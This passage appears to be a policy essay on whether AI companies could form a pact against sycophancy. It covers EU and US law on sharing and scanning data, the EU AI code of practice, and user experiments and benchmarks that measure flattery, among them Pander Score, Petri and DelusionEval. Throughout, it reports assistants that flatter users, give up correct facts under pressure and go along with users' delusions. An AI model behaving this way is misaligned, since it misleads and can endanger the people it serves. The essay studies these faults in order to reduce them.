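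The EU restored the exemption on 31 July 2026, and it will expire again on 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The text excludes any message to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This seems to rule out the Internet Watch Foundation's preferred method of checking a picture before the app encrypts it. France accepted the new law but objected that this wording was very broad, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

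A permanent law is still under negotiation. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the dispute in June was over whether services may choose to scan all users or must scan only suspects. Letting services choose to scan everyone would keep the scheme voluntary but expose innocent people's messages to scanning. Requiring them to scan only suspects would protect most users' privacy, but somebody would have to identify the suspects first.

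### Limits on sharing personal data

The exemption lifts only the ePrivacy Directive's restrictions. Companies must still obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. A suspected scammer's phone number or email address is usually such information, so the GDPR applies to many of the signals that companies exchange.

Under the GDPR, a company first needs one of six legal bases for using personal data. The companies that scanned messages chose different ones for similar work. Microsoft and LinkedIn said they were performing a task in the public interest. Google relied on protecting somebody's vital interests and on its own "legitimate interests", and Meta and Yubo, a social app, cited all three. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must weigh its purpose against the person's rights. A bank that shares a fraudster's phone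 number has a strong case, but an AI company that passed a lonely user's conversations to a competitor would have a weak one, especially if they revealed a health condition, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

The company must also use no more data than it needs, a principle called minimisation. Under the 2026 exemption, software that scans text may look for patterns of abuse but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it, and the company must delete the data within 12 months. The human check matters because software that judges new material makes more mistakes than hash matching, which looks for copies of known images. At Yubo, moderators took no action in 13% of the cases the software flagged in 2024. At Google, whose figure covers only hash matching,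 reviewers rejected 0.54%.

Sending personal data outside the EU requires further safeguards. All five companies used legal mechanisms such as standard contract clauses, which oblige the recipient to protect the data. All except Meta also reported complying with the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies promise protections similar to Europe's. The EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, so a pact that relied on the framework alone could suddenly lose its legal basis for sending data to the US.

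Makers of AI assistants could avoid most of these limits by exchanging information that contains no personal data, such as an invented conversation in which a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54. A company could send this conversation to rivals in ten countries, along with its own model's score and a description of the training error that caused the failure. Real conversations would be more informative, but members would have to remove anything that could identify the user, which is difficult when someone has spent weeks describing their marriage.

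### Private searches in the United States

In the EU, companies wanted a law that would let them scan messages. In the United States, a law requiring them to scan could make the results useless in court. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a private company acting on its own. In a 1984 case, Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents could look inside without a warrant because the employees had already done so.

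But if the government directs the search, courts treat the company as its agent. The search may then need a warrant, and a judge can exclude the evidence if there wasn't one. Strong encouragement can have the same effect as an order. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules permitted but didn't require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. The court upheld the tests as reasonable.

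For this reason, the law that requires companies to report child-abuse material does not require them to look for it. A company that scans to protect its own business has a good argument that it is acting privately.

Investigators can still go too far by searching more than a company did. AOL's software once matched a picture attached to an email and forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC had acted as part of the government or as its agent, and had searched more than AOL had. In 2021 another appeals court ruled against the police after an officer opened pictures that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have accepted similar evidence.

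A voluntary scheme can be legally safer than a compulsory one. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for planned crimes, a defendant could argue that the search was unconstitutional, even if a company could lawfully have run the same search voluntarily. A government could create the same risk by quietly pressing a pact's members to search.

This argument against compulsory searches of users barely applies to compulsory tests of products. An auditor who asks an assistant 200 invented questions doesn't use anyone's private messages, so a sycophancy law could require such tests without endangering a criminal case.

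### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI starts with one jurisdiction and draws in foreign companies that want to do business there, whereas the pacts described so far start with a group of companies that try to extend their rules to more countries. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

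Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it obeys the law. The act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines followed a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

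By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed. Companies that haven't signed the whole code must still obey the act if they offer models in the EU, so they gain less by refusing than they would by staying out of a purely private pact.

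The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk". It lists four risks that their makers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company has to test the model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, reduce the risk if necessary and report to the Commission's AI Office.

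The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. An assistant that steered millions of voters towards one candidate would clearly qualify. Ordinary sycophancy fits less well. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached hundreds of millions of people, but the model agreed with each of them instead of pushing them towards a common belief, and OpenAI had not planned for it to be sycophantic. The definition does mention long conversations and influence that people cannot easily detect, so a company could reasonably test for flattery, though the code doesn't clearly require it.

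The code's rules on serious incidents may matter more to users. A signatory must tell the authorities within 10 days if it has good reason to suspect that its model led to a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. This could cover a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged for months. None of the joint pledges AI companies made between 2023 and 2026 has a comparable deadline. However, the reports go to regulators, so users and rival companies may not learn from them.

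The AI Act bans AI systems of any size, including small companion apps, from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A company whose model became sycophantic by accident could argue that it had no such purpose.

The EU has this influence because companies want access to its large market, but a company can decide that access isn't worth the trouble of complying. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-interpreting models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A smaller country has less market access to offer, so it has a reason to adopt another jurisdiction's standard rather than write its own code.

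### One assistant in many countries

A company usually serves the same underlying model everywhere, which helps a pact because a correction made in one place can reach every user. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it didn't need permission from each country, and users in Kenya benefited as much as those in California.

The right answer to a user's question can depend on where they live. British pharmacies can sell low-dose codeine tablets without a prescription, but Australian pharmacies cannot. Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025, although other places allow it. EU countries set different ages, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to online data processing. A global pact could therefore set the general duty and leave the details to local law.

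| Subject | Could be the same everywhere | Has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Keep a correct answer when the user objects | Questions about local laws and services |
| Suicide risk | Never encourage self-harm, and point to human help | The helpline, and any duty to alert somebody |
| Children | Stronger protection for minors | The age limit and acceptable proof of age |
| Medical advice | Urge emergency care for dangerous symptoms | Which medicines need a prescription |
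| Serious incidents | What counts, and how quickly to report it | The authority that receives the report |

The first row is the most promising for sycophancy, because facts such as 7 × 8 = 56 are the same in every country. The test would still need to run in many languages, since a model trained mostly on English text might resist pressure well in English but badly in Swahili. Ideas of politeness also differ, and a blunt correction that seems honest to one user may seem rude to another, so the test should count how often the assistant abandons the facts and not score its tone.

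Some governments also control which facts an assistant may state. Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", so a chatbot that gave Chinese users a full account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would put its maker at legal risk. A Chinese company could join a pact that tested assistants on arithmetic and first aid, but not one that tested them on modern history. Dropping political questions would allow wider membership, but the pact would then ignore cases where an assistant tells people what their government wants them to hear.

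Companies can also give different countries different protections. Character.AI, for example, added age checks in Australia after the regulator there demanded answers. A pact with a minimum standard for every country would need tests of each assistant from several countries, including small ones whose regulators have never contacted the company.

### Models outside any member's control

All of this assumes that a company runs its own model. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall or correct their copies or see their conversations. If OpenAI had released the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o, some companion apps might still be using it.

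A pact could require members to test open models for sycophancy before releasing them, which would help people who use the models unchanged. But a small company could download one, retrain it on conversations in which the assistant always agrees, and sell it as a devoted companion, and the original developer would still have kept its promise. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Making a model more flattering would take a tiny fraction of that.

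The maker of an AI companion needs other companies to reach paying customers. It may rent servers from Amazon, offer the app through Apple's store and take payments by Visa card, and each of those companies could require a sycophancy test by contract. Because they operate in many countries, they could impose the test on a developer whose own government showed no interest. They might also shut out lawful products, as happened with adult games. No pact could cover a person who runs the model on a laptop, because that person needs none of these companies.

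## Whether a pact could reduce sycophancy

A pact on sycophancy is worth having only if flattering answers harm people. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how agreeable they are. Most found some harm, but its size depends on what they compared the sycophantic assistant with.

### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments,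 in which people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. In messages to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with three-quarters after critical advice.

A warmer or cooler tone made no difference to these judgments, so a company could not fix the problem by making its assistant less warm. Telling people that the advice came from AI did not help either. This suggests that the permanent on-screen warning the attorneys general requested may not help, although a warning about flattery itself might work better.

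These experiments had no neutral assistant, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people that did include one. A single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore explain part of what Cheng and her colleagues found, though the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

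Longer use of a sycophantic assistant had a small effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives. In a three-week study, 1,364 Americans were split between those who discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant and those who used no assistant. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as to ask close friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people. One person would hardly notice a difference of 0.19 points. It would matter more if it kept growing, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it would.

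Flattery can affect opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with 3,285 people that brief political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, but people thought they were biased and the sycophantic ones were not. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with an assistant's help. An ordinary model that wasn't told to flatter made people more confident and less likely to find the rule.

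*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the best evidence against alarm about sycophancy. The study gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to divide money among investments or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either consulted an assistant or decided alone. The assistant made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they consulted the assistant than if they decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart. Users seem to have learned useful facts from the advice and discounted some of the flattery.

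A sycophantic assistant can therefore be better than none. But when the researchers told the assistant to flatter more, the gap between the two groups was no longer measurably smaller than among people who had decided alone. The decisions also took minutes and did not involve marriage or mental health, so the results provide little evidence about the long, personal conversations in which the worst known cases developed.

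### What users prefer

Users like being flattered, which gives each company a reason to break a pact. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the assistant again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In the three-week study, the sycophantic group kept finding their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, which makes it less likely that users will soon tire of flattery.

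However, more flattery does not keep raising approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed a small difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people enjoyed the extra-sycophantic assistant less and thought it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

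Ordinary models may already flatter users about as much as users want. If so, competition gives companies little reason to add flattery but a good reason not to remove it, as in the free-rider example at the start. The experiments measured ratings and intentions, not cancelled subscriptions, so it is still unknown how many subscribers, if any, a company would lose by cutting flattery.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

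The simplest tests change only the user's stated view. For example, one simulated user says they are conservative, another says they are liberal, and both ask the model the same question about the size of government. If the answer changes to match the user's view, the model is sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a widely used set of such prompts, in which each user gives some personal background and asks the model to pick one of two positions. On the prompts about language-processing research, Naveed and Fain's default model agreed with the user 72% of the time. A model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time if equal numbers of users held each view.

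A forced choice misses partial surrender, such as an assistant that calls a doomed plan "risky but promising". Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure it on a continuous scale. They wrote 349 factual claims and had AI models generate 32 prompts about each, from sceptical to convinced. Other AI models then judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim, as a probability p. The researchers converted each probability to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fitted a line for each claim:

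log-odds of the reply = a + b × log-odds of the prompt

The Pander Score is 100 times the average b, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0. If a model with a score of 28 expresses 50% confidence in a claim to an undecided user, it will express about 65% to a user who seems 90% sure. A model with a score of 70 will express about 82%.

| Model, August 2026 | Score when the user asks a question | Score when the user assigns a task |
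|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

The tasks in the last column rest on an assumption that the model ought to question. For example, a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms might ask for a report that justifies sending the patient home. All 18 models tested scored higher for sycophancy on tasks than on questions, so a pact that tested only conversation would miss much of the problem, especially as assistants take on more work. The test is in English and covers only single replies, and a model that ignored good evidence could still score well.

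Personal advice often has no correct answer, so researchers compare models' judgments with people's. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The 11 models tested, including the now outdated GPT-4o, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. One variant of the test avoids relying on Reddit users, who have their own biases, by giving the model each side's account of the same conflict. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it has probably flattered at least one of them.

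Delusions usually build up over many messages. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They gave newer models 589 excerpts and asked for the next reply. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained, but so did a fresh run of GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, even an unchanged model would tend to look better the second time. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often as the excerpts got longer, which suggests that short tests understate the danger.

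### Where the tests disagree

Small changes in wording can reverse the result of a sycophancy test. SycEval, a test in which the user disputes the model's answer, had suggested that models give in more often when the objection comes before the answer than after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the milder early objections named a specific alternative answer while the milder late ones did not. When they named an alternative in both, the result reversed in three of five setups. When they moved a formatting instruction from the objection to the question, one model gave in 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. They used small open models, so the effects may differ in ChatGPT or Gemini. Still, a company facing a penalty would have good reason to dispute a score based on a single wording.

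Tests of sycophancy also measure different things. Claude Fable 5 hardly changes its factual claims to suit the user. But according to Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The figures may cover other versions of Claude, but both results could be true of the same model, because an assistant can be firm about facts and still agree with a husband that his wife is being unreasonable. A pact would need separate limits for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy in personal advice.

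### The 2025 cross-test and Petri

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) says both companies relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI tested whether Claude models resisted manipulation, made up facts or schemed. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in those tests, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes went along with users' apparent delusions in longer conversations. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust model overall, according to Techzine (2025). Anthropic therefore published results that favoured a competitor, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other honestly.

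The comparison was rough because OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models, which probably made Claude look stronger, and because its automated graders made mistakes. OpenAI concluded that standard testing tools would make such exercises easier. The exercise also depended on goodwill. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the exercise. A pact could remove the risk of losing access this way by requiring members to give testers access even during unrelated disputes.

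In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free, open-source tool that uses AI models to test other models. It works in three steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a user who believes he has overturned modern physics.
2. An "auditor" model plays the user over many messages and adapts to the replies.
3. A "judge" model reads the conversation and scores it for sycophancy and other faults.

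Because the auditor improvises, a company cannot simply train its model on the questions. Improvisation also makes scores harder to compare, since two models never face quite the same conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes another free tool from Anthropic, which generates many scenarios to estimate how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Small companion-app makers could use both tools instead of building their own. But a pact should not let one member's model judge all the others. Botas and colleagues reduced that problem by using judges from two companies and discarding cases where the judges disagreed too much.

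### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose an assistant gives sycophantic answers in 8% of test conversations, and its maker wants to know whether a new release has raised the rate to 12%. The sample should be large enough to detect a real rise of that size 80% of the time (80% power). If nothing has changed, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time (the 5% level). The number of conversations needed for each release is:

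n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.12, the brackets contain 0.0736 + 0.1056 = 0.1792, and dividing by 0.04² gives 112. Multiplying by about 7.85 gives roughly 880 conversations per release. Even a small company could afford to have software generate and grade that many. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% would take about 3,200, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the sample.

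The calculation assumes a perfect grader. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how assistants use their memory of a user, compared an automated sycophancy grader with human labels on 50 replies. The two agreed 78% of the time. The published rates imply that the grader caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies but also flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. With those error rates, a true sycophancy rate of 8% would be measured as 31%, and a true rate of 12% as 33%. Detecting the rise from 8% to 12% would then take about 7,200 conversations per release. Fifty replies are too few to measure a grader's errors precisely, but these results show why a pact's members should check their grader before arguing about scores.

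False alarms also matter once a bad score carries a penalty. If ten companies each released an update every month, the pact would require 120 comparisons a year. Testing at the 5% level would produce about three false reports of increased sycophancy a year, even if no model's sycophancy had changed. A second test on fresh conversations would clear most of the companies wrongly flagged.

### What members could share

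Members could start with shared sycophancy tests, since a company gives up little by contributing questions. But if every member can see the questions, each can train its model on the answers without making it more honest elsewhere. An outside body could publish sample questions, keep the real ones secret and replace them regularly. A company's score should exclude any questions it wrote.

Lessons about training would be more valuable and harder to obtain. Rivals got a free warning when OpenAI explained how thumbs-up ratings contributed to the GPT-4o failure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Companies probably know much more from unpublished experiments, but training details are trade secrets. They could share a mistake and its effect without revealing the full training method, for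 example that a certain kind of reward raised sycophancy by five points.

Incident reports carry more legal risk. A report that an assistant had encouraged a user's delusion for three weeks would help other companies look for the same fault, but it would also help the user's lawyers. A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem for American hospitals by keeping many of the safety reports they share with approved organisations out of court. AI companies can't give each other that protection by contract, so Congress or the states would have to grant it. Any such law should protect only the shared report and leave the underlying chat logs available to an injured user. Georgetown Law also wants companies to publish a timeline of each response and to reply to high-risk outputs within 24 hours.

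Real conversations can reveal patterns that invented ones miss, but they are private and hard to anonymise. *DelusionEval* suggests asking people who believe they were harmed to donate their transcripts. Its eighteen donors are too few to represent all users, and relying on volunteers leaves out people who have died or who still believe their delusions. With users' consent, a pact could collect a larger set and let approved researchers run tests on it without giving copies to the pact's members.

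### Clinical standards for users in crisis

Mental-health professionals already have methods that AI companies could adapt. The Columbia scale gives clinicians a common way to describe how serious a person's suicidal thoughts are. Some crisis hotlines use Question, Persuade, Refer, a method ordinary people can also learn, in which the helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and directs them to it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes these methods. It is a guide for a workshop held in March 2026 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit with 145 partner organisations. More than 50 people attended, including staff of AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises.

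The companies have not agreed on how to recognise a crisis, what an assistant should say or when it should involve a human. A strict rule could also do harm. Robert Litman, a pioneer of suicide prevention, estimated that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If an assistant called the police about all 100, at least 96 calls would concern people who would have survived that period anyway, and some of them might be hurt or become wary of seeking help. Ending the conversation could leave a person alone in a crisis. Good crisis care therefore requires an assistant to resist sycophancy by staying supportive without agreeing that the situation is hopeless.

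Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what the companies tell each other. A written standard could add to the legal risk, because a grieving family's lawyer could use it to show what the company should have done, but it could also protect a company that had followed it. In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI promised guidance for parents and clinicians and said it worked with more than 260 mental-health experts. That work may improve ChatGPT, but it does not bind OpenAI or any rival to a common standard.

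### Who could supply a penalty

Members could agree to fine each other, but a company could avoid the fines by leaving. Other organisations have more power over reluctant companies. The last column of the table describes possible steps, none of which is yet a general rule.

| Source of pressure | What exists | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google can remove apps that break their rules | A sycophancy test as a condition of sale |
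| Insurers | Insurers can charge more for AI risks or refuse to cover them | Prices or cover that depend on test results |
| Large buyers | Governments and employers can set contract terms | A maximum sycophancy score in those contracts |
| Courts | State and private lawsuits against OpenAI are pending | A rule on when flattery makes a company liable |

App stores could act fastest, but Google has a conflict of interest because it runs one and sells its own assistant, and people can also reach chatbots through a web browser. Insurers need claims data to set prices, and everyday flattery produces few claims. Large buyers may be useful because they have a reason to pay for candour. An employee may enjoy hearing that her sales forecast is excellent, but her employer loses money if it is wrong. A 2025 presidential order already requires US agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" language models,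 although its main target was political bias. Pressure from large buyers would not affect a companion app whose only customers are its users.

A company can also create internal penalties. Georgetown Law proposes tying executives' pay to safety results and ensuring that their pay does not reward sycophantic design that keeps users coming back. A pact could require this of every member, and auditors could check the pay contracts more easily than they could judge whether a chatbot is sycophantic.

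### A pact or liability

A pact could address harms that courts handle badly. If flattery led 10 million users into poor decisions that cost them $5 each on average, the total loss would be $50 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $5. A class action could combine the claims, but the users would still have to show which losses came from flattery. Liability will therefore push companies to prevent the worst cases first and may leave ordinary flattery alone. A pact could address ordinary flattery with a shared test. Pander Scores range from 1 to 28, which shows that some companies have already solved part of the problem. If companies are not competing to flatter more, as Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison suggests, members would only have to agree on a modest reduction.

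Supporters of liability can answer that even a modest reduction in sycophancy lowers users' approval. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require tests before release. Earlier pacts support the case for liability. British banks that had stayed out of the voluntary refund code raised their refunds after the law made them pay, and the chip-card liability shift led shops to buy new terminals. Z.ai, whose model had the highest Pander Score, has no obvious reason to join a pact that would publicise that score, but a law could cover the company anyway.

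Liability without a testing duty discourages testing, because a company that measures a rise in sycophancy from 8% to 12% and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never ran the test can say it did not know. A law could remove that advantage by requiring every maker to run a common test and publish the result. The companies could write the test together, since they know their models best, and a regulator could approve it and check the results. The Australian chatbot codes already divide the work roughly this way for other harms.

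A purely voluntary pact would probably do more to stop assistants abandoning correct facts than to stop them taking the user's side in personal matters. Factual errors are easier to measure, and business customers want fewer of them. A personal quarrel has no agreed right answer, and validation pleases the paying user, so companies are less likely to give it up without a penalty. This could be too pessimistic if candour drives away fewer users than their ratings suggest. Companies could check by comparing cancellations among users given more and less flattering versions of the same assistant.
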